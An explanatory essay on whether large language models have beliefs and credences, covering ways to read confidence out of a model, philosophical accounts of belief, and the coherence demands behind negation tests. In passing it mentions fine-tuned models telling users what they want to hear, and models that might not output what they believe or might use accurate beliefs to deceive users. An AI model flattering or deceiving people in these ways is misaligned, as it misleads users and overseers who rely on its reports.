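# Whether Language Models Have Beliefs, and What Negation Tests Can Show

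## What are beliefs and credences, and where in a language model might they be?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether such a model believes anything, or whether talk of its beliefs is only a convenient way to describe its output. Formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies belief with mathematical tools, offers one way to test this. A believer's attitudes should be consistent with each other, and the simplest case is negation. Someone who is nearly certain that a shop is open should have almost no confidence that it is not open. A negation test checks whether a model's answers, or the numbers it computes on the way to them, are consistent in this way.

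### Belief, suspension and credence

Belief, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is the attitude people have when they regard something as true, and it typically disposes them to act as if it were true. Suppose Ana has a headache on a Sunday and wonders whether the pharmacy is open. If she believes it is open, she will probably walk there. If she disbelieves it, meaning she believes it is not open, she will probably stay at home. If she has thought about it and cannot tell, she suspends judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* lists belief, disbelief and suspension as the three attitudes for full belief, the kind that is all or nothing.

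Suspending judgement about a claim takes more than having no belief about it either way. In *Suspended Judgment*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2013) points out that most people have never had a belief about whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on July 24, 1967, but they hadn't suspended judgement about it either. Considering the question isn't enough, because someone may start thinking about it, get interrupted and forget it. Friedman concludes that suspending judgement involves a distinct attitude of settled indecision. On her view, a language model in which nothing corresponds to a claim would not count as suspending judgement about it.

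Ana may also be fairly sure without being certain. A credence is a degree of confidence, written as a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Ana might have a credence of 0.8 that the pharmacy is open. Epistemologists have long disputed whether full belief is just a sufficiently high credence or a separate state. The term "doxastic attitude" covers full belief, disbelief, suspension of judgment and credence.

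All of these are attitudes to propositions, which are what sentences express rather than the sentences themselves. An English speaker who utters "Snow is white" and a German speaker who utters "Schnee ist weiss" have said the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* identifies that thing as the proposition both sentences express. Ana's belief about the pharmacy is likewise the same whether she says "It's open on Sundays" or "On Sundays it's open". A language model takes in particular strings of words, so anyone who wants to credit it with a belief has to get from those strings to the propositions they express.

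### How a language model turns text into a prediction

Nearly all the models in this debate are transformers, a type of neural network. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains the design using the unfinished sentence "Mike Trout plays for the". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Then it converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token and its position.

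These vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model recomputes every token's vector from its current vector and those of the tokens before it. The new vector for "plays" can therefore draw on "Mike" and "Trout", which come before it, but not on "for", which comes after. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model bases its prediction on the last token's vector at the final layer, so any information in the sentence that affects the prediction has to reach that vector.

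The model uses it to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. After "Mike Trout plays for the", the token "Angels" should get a high probability. To generate text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. This random choice is called sampling, and because of it the same question can get different answers.

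The model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training. In pre-training, an algorithm shows the model the opening of a passage, compares its prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights to give that token a higher probability next time. Developers then fine-tune the model. In the best-known form of fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers and developers train it towards the highly rated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) remark in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this makes models more conversational and better at telling users what they want to hear.

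We could look for beliefs in several places in a language model, though none of them is labelled "belief". The weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next, while hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular text. This difference roughly parallels the one psychologists draw between a standing belief, which a person has even while asleep, and an occurrent belief, which is at the front of the mind. The other places to look are the next-token probabilities, which the model computes from the hidden states, and the words it finally produces.

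### Four ways to assign a credence to a model

A readout is any procedure that extracts a credence from a model. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) sorts the common readouts into three groups and illustrates them with the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A fourth kind of readout uses the model's hidden states.

**Asking for a number.** A researcher can ask a model "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and, if it outputs "75%", record a credence of 0.75. This needs no technical access, but Keeling and Street think it unreliable. The output is sampled at random, so another run might have produced a different number. Training also makes models good at imitating how people talk about their confidence, which could explain the number without any reference to an inner state. Earlier studies cited in *Measurement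 Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the wording of the request matters too. Small models do especially badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), fine-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights, when asked only for a percentage, give a near-maximal figure more than 90% of the time, whether their answer is right or wrong.

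**Counting answers.** Here the researcher asks "Who directed Fight Club?" a hundred times. If the model answers "David Fincher" 95 times, the estimated credence is about 0.95. If it answers "David Fincher" 40 times, "Quentin Tarantino" 25 times and "Sofia Coppola" 35 times, the estimate falls to about 0.4. The trouble is that the user controls how varied the answers are. One control, the temperature T, enters the formula that turns logits into probabilities. For a token k with logit x_k,

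p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Take a simplified case with only two possible answers, whose logits are 2 and 1. At T = 1 the leading answer has a probability of about 0.73. At T = 0.5 it has 0.88, and at T = 2 only 0.62, though nothing about the model has changed. Users can also restrict the lottery to the likeliest tokens, which makes the answers more uniform still. Keeling and Street suggest a principled choice: keep the temperature normally used in training, which is 1, and leave the lottery unrestricted. That removes the distortion. It does not explain why the frequency of an answer should match a credence in the first place, and they say that such an explanation is still missing.

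**Reading the probability of "True".** The researcher gives the model the text "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and, instead of sampling an answer, looks up the probability that the next token is "True". If it is 0.75, so is the credence. This avoids the randomness of sampling, but it measures the probability of a token, whereas a credence is about a proposition. Keeling and Street point out that if the question is "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", the model could affirm the claim with "Yes", "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of "Yes" alone is too low. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens helps, but some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". The natural fix is to divide the affirmative total by the sum of the affirmative and negative totals. With 0.60 on affirmative tokens, 0.15 on negative ones and 0.25 on everything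 else, the credence is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8.

But "everything else" includes "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which express attitudes to the claim just as much as "Yes" does. There is no obvious way to merge a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. The result also depends on phrasing, because "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?". If each probability were a credence, the model would have two credences in one proposition. This is a serious objection to treating any single token probability as *the* credence, though a pattern across many phrasings might still do better.

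**Training a probe.** A probe is a small separate model that receives a language model's hidden state for a statement, rather than the text, and predicts whether the statement is true. Researchers train it on hidden states for statements they already know to be true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are contemplating. A successful probe shows that the hidden states carry information about truth, but not that the information works as a belief. Keeling and Street offer the counterexample of a system that has only desires. If the strength of those desires happened to correlate with the truth of what the system desired, a probe could predict truth from them just as well.

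The four readouts can disagree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that probes can partly tell small models' right answers from wrong ones on questions where the models' stated confidence is nearly useless for doing so. The probes score between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is less clear whether stated numbers or token probabilities are better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached different conclusions, and shows that the method of comparison can change which one appears better even when the answers stay the same. So a claim that a model "has a credence of 0.8" means little unless it specifies which readout produced the number.

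### Why bets and choices are harder to use

Psychologists and economists who study human beliefs have long known that people's reports can mislead, so they often look at choices instead. If someone who can have either a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows picks the rain bet, they presumably think rain more likely. A scoring rule goes further and recovers the credence itself. Under the Brier rule, a person who announces the number r receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − r² dollars if it turns out false. For someone whose real credence is c, the expected payment is

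c[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − c)(1 − r²)

Ana's expected payment is largest when r = c, so if she wants more money, she should announce her actual credence. For example, if her credence that the pharmacy is open is 0.7, her expected payment is 79 cents for announcing 0.7, 75 cents for announcing 0.5, and 70 cents for announcing 1.

Herrmann and Levinstein object that none of this applies to a language model. A researcher can promise a model money, but the model cannot receive any, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Without the incentive, the number a model announces under the Brier rule is no better evidence of its credence than any other number it states.

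In their 2023 paper the two philosophers had already set out four obstacles to measuring a model's beliefs:

- *Self-reports are unreliable.* Models produce confident falsehoods, and a question about a model's beliefs will probably not cause it to inspect its own hidden states. It only has to produce an answer of the sort that training favoured.
- *Behaviour is limited.* People who keep buying shares in an index fund reveal that they expect it to rise, even if they never say so. A language model only outputs tokens.
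- *Everything depends on context.* A model can base its response on anything in the prompt, and on what the prompt leaves out, so no clever wording gets outside the conversation to what the model "really" thinks. Experiments on people have a milder form of this problem.
- *The internals are opaque.* Researchers can see every number in the network, but the numbers do not come with meanings attached.

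The point about limited behaviour is now the most dated, because there is more behaviour to observe. Herrmann and Levinstein could still write in 2024 that models do not engage in long-term planning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that break goals into plans, call software tools, retrieve documents and act over many steps, often alongside other models.

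Hypothetical bets have turned out to be more informative than the objection about payment suggests. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the hidden werewolf in a party game, and how social science experiments would turn out. Each model got 16 prompts per case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. Many of the decisions were the same choice worded differently. For example, a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the probability is above 1/3. They therefore paired it with an instruction to act when the probability is above 1/3, and with a version in which missing a true case is penalized twice as heavily as a false alarm.

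Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict the responses they had held back. For the more capable models, it ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that the other responses gave together. These results support simply asking a model for its probability much more than the findings on small models do. Weaker models showed framing effects, and often required a higher probability before acting when the choice was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models have beliefs, because their test measures only how well attributing a belief predicts behaviour.

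Context also makes it hard to say what a model believes. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason before giving a probability, roughly half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which line of reasoning happened to be sampled. It may therefore make sense to ask what a model believes at a particular point in a conversation, as well as what it believes in general.

Even if a language model's internals are opaque, researchers with full access to them can do things they can't do with a human subject. They can read every hidden state, and they can change one and observe how the output changes, which is called steering. They can also restart the model from exactly the same state, with no memory of earlier questions. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose searching for an internal representation of truth, by which they mean a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or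 false, or with some level of confidence, and whose tag then helps determine the output. A tag that had no effect on the output would not guide anything the model does. On some accounts of belief, no such mechanism is necessary.

Probing and steering require access to a model's hidden states, which researchers do not always have. For one commercial model, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) could use only methods that need at most the 20 highest logits.

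## What would make it true that a language model believes something?

Whether a believer needs an internal tag for truth depends on what belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. They also disagree about whether a believer has to be coherent. Suppose a user asks a language model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, then asks whether it is false that Canberra is the capital, and the model outputs "Yes" both times. Some philosophers could say that the model has two conflicting beliefs, while others would take the answers as a sign that it has no belief on the matter.

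### Four accounts of belief

Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and functions as a belief. Jerry Fodor required such states to cause behaviour and to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. To believe that Canberra is Australia's capital, a model would need something in its weights or hidden states that represents this and affects its output accordingly. Good answers are not enough, since a program could look up every answer in an enormous table. On this account, coherence is mostly a standard for judging beliefs. A mind can store a claim in one place and its negation in another, as people presumably do when they haven't noticed a contradiction in their views. Fodor's condition still requires some coherence, because states that never combined in sensible ways would not be beliefs.

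Dispositionalists instead treat belief as a pattern of tendencies. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will tend to name it when asked, correct people who say Sydney, and look for parliament there. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also includes tendencies to draw conclusions and to have inner reactions, such as surprise at contrary evidence. He accepts that when someone fits the pattern only partly, it is sometimes neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that they believe. A chatbot that names Canberra however the user words the question fits much of the pattern, though it is unclear whether it could feel surprise. If it also agrees that Canberra is not the capital, it fits less well, because rejecting the negation is part of the pattern. So having a belief involves some coherence between closely related answers, but does not require consistency with everything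 else the believer thinks.

Interpretationists, among them Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, try to make sense of an agent as a whole. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, provided the behaviour is complex enough. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Dennett used the example of a chess computer, whose moves an opponent can predict by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. On this view, how the system works inside doesn't matter. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an image adapted from W. V. Quine, of bushes trimmed into identical elephants although their twigs are arranged differently.

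For interpretationists, coherence is part of having beliefs. An interpreter can work out what an agent believes only by first assuming that its beliefs are largely true and fit together. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Davidson and Lewis made coherence a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all. The agent can still make mistakes, and Lewis thought we should even attribute errors to it if we would have made them ourselves with the same evidence and training. But if a model said "Yes" to nearly every claim and also to its negation, an interpreter would have no beliefs to attribute to it.

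Functionalists define a belief by its causes and effects. Perception and testimony produce it, and it combines with desires to produce actions and with other beliefs to produce new ones. Anything that plays this role is a belief, whether it is made of neurons or computer chips. Keeling and Street point out that anyone who thinks people and models could have the same kind of credences needs some view like this, because the two differ so much physically. On this view, whether beliefs require coherence depends on how much reasoning the role includes. If it includes a tendency to give up a claim on accepting its negation, having beliefs requires some coherence. If the role is only to register evidence and guide action, a belief can play that role even if it conflicts with other beliefs.

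### Can a next-token predictor believe anything?

Some critics think that the way developers train language models already rules out belief. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to statistics about how words combine, without any reference to meaning. They called it a "stochastic parrot". Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. He allowed that it contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. But someone who remarks that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda is using a figure of speech. The argument goes roughly as follows:

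1. Developers train a language model only to predict the next token.
2. Its internal mechanisms therefore only model which words are likely to follow which.
3. Such mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether the words are true.
4. Belief requires a capacity to tell truth from falsehood, so the model has no beliefs.

Levinstein and Herrmann object that a training goal does not determine the means a system uses to reach it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about how companies will perform. A model might likewise track what is true because this helps it predict text. In their later paper, they add a comparison with evolution, which selects for reproductive success rather than truth but has still produced people who track the truth about many things.

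The reply defeats the argument as it stands, but it shows only that language models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann cite theoretical work on situations where an agent does better by misperceiving what is at stake, and on others where forming beliefs before acting brings no benefit. Text prediction could be partly like this. To predict posts by people who think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model should give "Sydney" a high probability. It needs to track what these writers think, and the truth is useful only so far as it helps with that. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, but concede that they have not answered the charge that a language model has no model of the world. A sceptic could accept that something inside the network correlates with truth and still deny that it represents anything.

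In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) try to answer that charge using conditions that various philosophers have placed on representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, and have a structure that mirrors what it represents. It should also owe its role to selection. They argue that training counts as selection because it adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error.

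Much of their case rests on Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data contained no rules or description of the board, but probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the hidden states, with an error rate of 1.7%. The probes might have computed the board from traces of the moves. To rule this out, the researchers edited the hidden states to change a square, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. They also trained a model without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, and it did just as well on those games as on the others.

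This is strong evidence that a model trained only to predict can learn more than which words follow which, but it is weaker evidence about Canberra. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules of Othello are a bit like a grammar, in that they permit some moves and not others. Later researchers also found signs that Othello-GPT chooses moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles.

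Ordinary language models provide further evidence on both sides. Researchers found that Llama 2's hidden states for place names encode the places' geographical positions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for rhyming words become active before the model writes the line that leads to the rhyme, so it does more than pick one word at a time. But models sometimes handle a fact in the form "A is B" and fail when the question requires "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases a model may have very complex representations that depend heavily on context.

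### Does belief have to aim at truth?

Even a model that represents the world might have no beliefs, because not all representations are beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares believing with imagining. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, you can imagine that you are without making a mistake, but believing it would be a mistake even if it made you more confident in the kitchen. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false.

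They argue that nothing inside a purely pre-trained model has this standard. Its internal states are supposed to help it match the text it was trained on. If a simplified and inaccurate picture of the world did this better than an accurate one, the inaccurate picture would be fulfilling its function. So a pre-trained model could represent the world, even correctly, without believing anything. This improves on the parrot argument because it does not require denying that the model has a picture of the world.

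The conclusion is different for most chatbots that people use. When human raters reward truthful answers during fine-tuning, truth can become part of the function of the model's internal states, which can then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera could have a similar effect, if what it records influences the model's internal states the way perception influences ours. Training on texts that developers selected for being true could also have this effect, but training on texts that merely happen to be true would not be enough.

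The distinction between pre-trained and fine-tuned models may be less clear than this suggests. Human brains evolved under pressure to survive and reproduce, yet truth is the standard for human beliefs. Similarly, if a state in a pre-trained model survived training because it was accurate and its accuracy improved predictions, accuracy may be part of its function too. Goldstein and Levinstein defend a view along these lines. Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise a problem with fine-tuning. Raters can only reward what they believe to be true, and they also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, so truth is only one of the things a fine-tuned model is trained for.

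Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because standards of rationality don't apply to it. They consider pre-trained models arational too. The internet is full of contradictions, and a model that learns contradictory text well should reproduce them. People's beliefs ought not to contain contradictions, because the world they learn from contains none. A model fine-tuned for truthfulness ought not to contradict itself either, but it was also pre-trained on contradictory text. If a researcher finds it contradicting itself, it is hard to tell whether it has failed to be rational or succeeded in learning its data.

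### Do models have credences?

Everything said so far concerns belief in general. Keeling and Street ask specifically about degrees of confidence, and defend three claims:

- Researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally.
- It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Even if models have them, the usual ways of measuring them may give wrong answers.

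The last claim rests on the problems with stated numbers, repeated answers and token probabilities. The support for the claim about meaning comes from rejecting two alternatives. The first is that talk of credences is shorthand for token probabilities. If so, a model could only have credences about which token comes next, but researchers also credit models with confidence about films and logic puzzles. The second is that researchers only want well-calibrated numbers, so that claims with a stated probability of 80% turn out true 80% of the time, and don't care how the model produces them. This doesn't fit researchers' stated aim of making models honest. A model could be well calibrated just by imitating a careful person, and some researchers say explicitly that this would not be enough.

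According to Keeling and Street, researchers who attribute credences to language models mean real mental states that help cause behaviour. Many economists use "credence" only for a number that summarizes an agent's consistent choices. Keeling and Street set this meaning aside partly because the evidence researchers offered in 2024 did not consist of choices. Smolin and Wilder have since provided evidence from bets and decisions, which makes the economists' meaning easier to apply to models.

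It is harder to establish whether the mental states exist. Models can navigate a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence, or credences, about where things are would explain this. Keeling and Street reply that statistical patterns in language might explain it just as well, so more work is needed before credences count as the best explanation. Probes that detect truth in hidden states don't settle the matter either, because the model might mark claims as true or false without having any degree of confidence in them.

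An experiment by Shai and colleagues, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, comes closer to showing degrees of belief. The researchers trained transformers on symbols from an artificial process with hidden states, like a machine that prints letters and switches between hidden settings, each of which makes some letters more common. An ideal observer could calculate how probable each setting is from the letters so far. Shai and colleagues found that the transformers' internal vectors encoded these probabilities in the geometric arrangement that theory predicted. Goldstein and Levinstein call them, in effect, the transformer's credences. A transformer can therefore represent graded uncertainty about something it never observes directly, but the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot does so for ordinary facts.

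Hofweber and colleagues take a more direct approach and define a credence for any language model. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and divide the total probability of assent by the combined total for assent and dissent. Keeling and Street rejected this ratio because it leaves out answers such as "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave them out because these answers describe the speaker's own state of mind. They analyse "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and count only the "p" as assent. That is reasonable for "I am quite sure", but a bare "perhaps" contains no assent to separate out. Their definition also relies on one wording of the question, and another wording could produce a different ratio. And it works only for models that answer sincerely, because if a model could lie, its answers would not reveal its credences.

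Under this definition, a model's credences should be coherent, but it can have credences even if they aren't. Suppose a model's credence in p is 0.8. When asked whether not-p is the case, it assigns a probability of 0.30 to assent and 0.30 to dissent, so its credence in not-p is 0.5. The two credences sum to 1.3, but they should sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues would still count both numbers as the model's credences and would count the mismatch against its rationality. An interpretationist who kept finding mismatches this large would start to doubt that the numbers were credences.

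### Does a believer have to want something?

On most theories, beliefs represent the world and combine with desires to produce action. Interpretationists think that a system can't have beliefs without desires, or desires without beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world, but much less confident that they have goals.

They don't think it matters that a language model mostly produces text, because a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding agents, which write code, test it and try something else if it fails. It is natural to say that such a system believes the error is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass.

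Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications. The user sets the agent's goals, and each session typically starts without memory of earlier ones. The agent may also have no single set of goals, because pre-training, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all influence its behaviour at once. The point about users is not very strong, since an architect who designs the house a client asked for still has beliefs about it. The lack of unified goals is more worrying, and it is related to what they consider potentially the most serious threat, that small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour. If no stable goals explain what a model does, interpretationists have little reason to attribute beliefs to it. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

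The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested the term "quasi-belief", which people can use without settling whether a model has beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really has the belief. An interpretationist might say that a good enough quasi-belief is simply a belief. A representationalist would also want to know about the system's internal states, and anyone who thinks belief requires consciousness would want to know whether the system is conscious. All of them can agree that a coding agent quasi-believes the error is in a certain file. A model that constantly contradicted itself would have few quasi-beliefs, because attributing them has to make sense of its behaviour.

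### Which thing would be the believer?

People who say that "ChatGPT believes" something could be talking about the trained network, a single conversation with it, or the character it plays.

The obvious place to look for a model's beliefs is the network itself. Keeling and Street presume that a model's credences, if it has any, are encoded in its weights, which stay the same across conversations. But the philosopher Grace Helton has argued that you have a belief only if you ought to change it when you meet strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do something only if you can. Nothing a user says can change the weights after training, so if Helton is right, the information stored in them may not amount to beliefs.

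A conversation does better on this point, because the model's hidden states and answers can change when a user gives it new information, for as long as the conversation lasts. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent. One that plays chess with you wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while another that you start the next day might be trying to write a good poem. This would explain why the same network behaves so differently across sessions. It also implies that millions of believers come and go every day. Some chatbots now save notes about a user and load them into later conversations, which makes it less clear where one believer ends and the next begins.

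A user can also ask a model to play a character who thinks the Earth is flat, and the model will output arguments for a flat Earth. Shanahan and colleagues have proposed understanding chatbots in general as playing roles. If the believer is the character, it believes the Earth is flat, though perhaps only in the sense that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer. The network's hidden states might still mark the claim as false. In that case, questions to the chatbot would reveal what the character believes, while a probe might reveal something about the network. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a related possibility, that the model has the same goal in every session, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always output what it believes.

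How researchers should run a negation test depends on whether the believer is the network or a single conversation. If they ask about a claim in one conversation and about its negation in another, both answers come from the same network. But if each conversation is a separate believer, conflicting answers are no more incoherent than a disagreement between two people. Researchers could instead ask both questions in the same conversation, but the first answer would then be part of the prompt for the second, and the second might be consistent with it only for that reason.

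### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what would make it useful to call an internal representation a belief, without trying to settle which account of belief is correct. They propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. They think there would be little point in saying that a model has beliefs if nothing in it met these standards.

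**Accuracy.** What researchers decode from the representation should mostly be correct on topics where they would expect the model to have true beliefs. They can test this with "Paris is in France" but not with "humans have free will", because nobody can say with confidence whether humans have free will. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs so well, and mostly false beliefs would not explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model could have been trained on misleading text, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test than accuracy. Accuracy can't be the only standard, because a representation of "true and easy to verify online" would score as well as a representation of truth on a list of well-established facts.

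**Coherence.** The representation should be consistent, or nearly so, and extend to logical combinations of sentences. If a method can extract the model's attitudes to "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also work for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Sentences with the same meaning, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same result. Researchers can check coherence even when they don't know the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for example, but it must be either even or odd. Like accuracy, coherence is not enough by itself, because other properties, such as being true in some imaginary world, have the same logical structure as truth.

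**Uniformity** requires that the same decoding method work for every subject. A representation would fail if it distinguished true from false claims about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities. It would also fail if it used the same direction in the space of hidden states for every subject, but with true and false reversed for some of them. This standard is partly for the researchers' benefit. If the model represented truth differently for every topic, it might still track truth, but researchers couldn't find out what it believed about a new topic. Herrmann and Levinstein expect that better methods could find uniformity where simple probes do not.

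The model should use the representation as one uses a belief when it determines its output. Suppose someone asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers then push its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends the newspaper instead, that is evidence that the representation was guiding its advice. Similar tests are easier for grammar. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should start to prefer "is" to "are" as the next word. It is often unclear what to expect from changing a belief, because the effect depends on what the model is trying to do. Accurate beliefs would help a model inform its users or deceive them, but the two aims would produce very different text.

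## What is an algebra of propositions, and what does closure under negation require?

Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed coherence standard requires attitudes to extend to logical combinations of sentences and to be consistent. The first requirement comes from formal epistemology and decision theory, where an agent's degrees of belief typically cover a whole algebra of propositions. A readout could fail this requirement by giving no usable result for negated sentences, or it could cover them all but fail the second by giving inconsistent results.

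### Building an algebra from two sentences

A common way to make propositions precise is to treat each one as the set of possible situations in which it is true. "Paris is in France" is then the set of all situations in which Paris is in France, including some where unrelated facts differ, such as Proust being Belgian. Logical words become operations on these sets. The negation of a proposition contains every situation that the proposition leaves out. The conjunction of two propositions ("and") contains the situations they share, and their disjunction ("or") contains every situation in at least one of them.

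An algebra of propositions is a set of propositions that contains the negation of each member and the conjunction of any two. It therefore also contains the disjunction of any two, because "p or q" is the negation of "not-p and not-q". Mathematicians call this a Boolean algebra.

Let p be "Paris is in France" and q be "Proust was French". Either can be true or false whatever the other is, so there are four kinds of situation, or cells: both are true, only p is true, only q is true, or neither is. Any proposition that we can build from p and q is a choice of which cells to include. With four cells there are 2⁴ = 16 choices:

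| Cells included | Propositions | How many |
|---|---|---|
| None | The contradiction, "p and not-p" | 1 |
| One | "p and q"; "p and not-q"; "not-p and q"; "not-p and not-q" | 4 |
| Two | p; not-p; q; not-q; "p and q are both true or both false"; "exactly one of p and q is true" | 6 |
| Three | "p or q"; "p or not-q"; "not-p or q"; "not-p or not-q" | 4 |
| All four | The tautology, "p or not-p" | 1 |

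The negation of a proposition consists of the cells that the proposition leaves out, so the negation of "p or q" is the single cell "not-p and not-q". Any combination of these sixteen propositions is also one of the sixteen.

Three independent sentences generate an algebra of 256 propositions, and five generate one of more than four billion, so experiments can test only a small sample. Sentences that constrain each other generate fewer propositions. For example, "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Ana" cannot both be true, which leaves three cells and eight propositions.

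### The probability axioms

Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a version for sentences, in which P(p) is the probability of p:

1. P(p) ≥ 0 for every p.
2. P(p) = 1 if p is a logical truth.
3. P(p or q) = P(p) + P(q) if p and q are logically incompatible.

The last of these is called finite additivity. Andrei Kolmogorov also required additivity for infinite sequences of propositions. That requirement is more controversial, but a test that uses a finite list of sentences doesn't need it.

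Suppose a model's credences in the four cells are 0.55 for "p and q", 0.25 for "p and not-q", 0.15 for "not-p and q" and 0.05 for "not-p and not-q". Additivity then fixes its credences in all sixteen propositions. Its credence in p is 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80, its credence in q is 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70, and its credence in "p or q" is 0.95.

Any four non-negative numbers that sum to 1 would have worked. A model could therefore be coherent even with a credence of 0.99 that Paris is not in France.

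### Five demands that are easy to confuse

The set of propositions to which a believer has some attitude must be closed under negation, but the set of propositions she fully believes is not closed. If it were, anyone who believed that Paris is in France would also have to believe that it isn't. If Ana believes that the pharmacy is open, she should disbelieve that it is not open. If she suspends judgement about whether it is open, she should also suspend judgement about whether it is not.

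People who ask whether a model is coherent may have any of five demands in mind:

- **Coverage:** if the believer has an attitude of a certain type to p and to q, she also has one of that type to not-p and to "p and q". Closure under negation is the part of this demand that concerns not-p.
- **The complement rule:** credences in p and in not-p sum to 1.
- **No contradictory pairs:** the believer does not fully believe both p and not-p.
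- **Conjunction closure:** if she fully believes p and fully believes q, she fully believes "p and q".
- **Equivalence:** she has the same attitude to any two sentences that are logically equivalent.

Coverage is the weakest demand in one respect, because it doesn't restrict which attitudes the believer has. Credences of 0.8 in p and 0.9 in not-p satisfy it. A probe computes a number from any hidden state, including those for negated sentences and gibberish, so coverage has to mean that the number measures the model's attitude to the sentence. This is hard to judge without looking at how the numbers fit together, so researchers usually test coverage and the complement rule together.

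How the complement rule bears on the demands on full belief depends on how credence relates to belief. According to the Lockean thesis, to believe something is to have a credence in it above some threshold. If the threshold is at least 0.5, anyone who obeys the complement rule will not believe both p and not-p, because two numbers that sum to 1 cannot both be above 0.5. But someone can also avoid believing both while breaking the rule. With a threshold of 0.85, someone with credences of 0.9 in p and 0.4 in not-p believes only p, even though her credences sum to 1.3.

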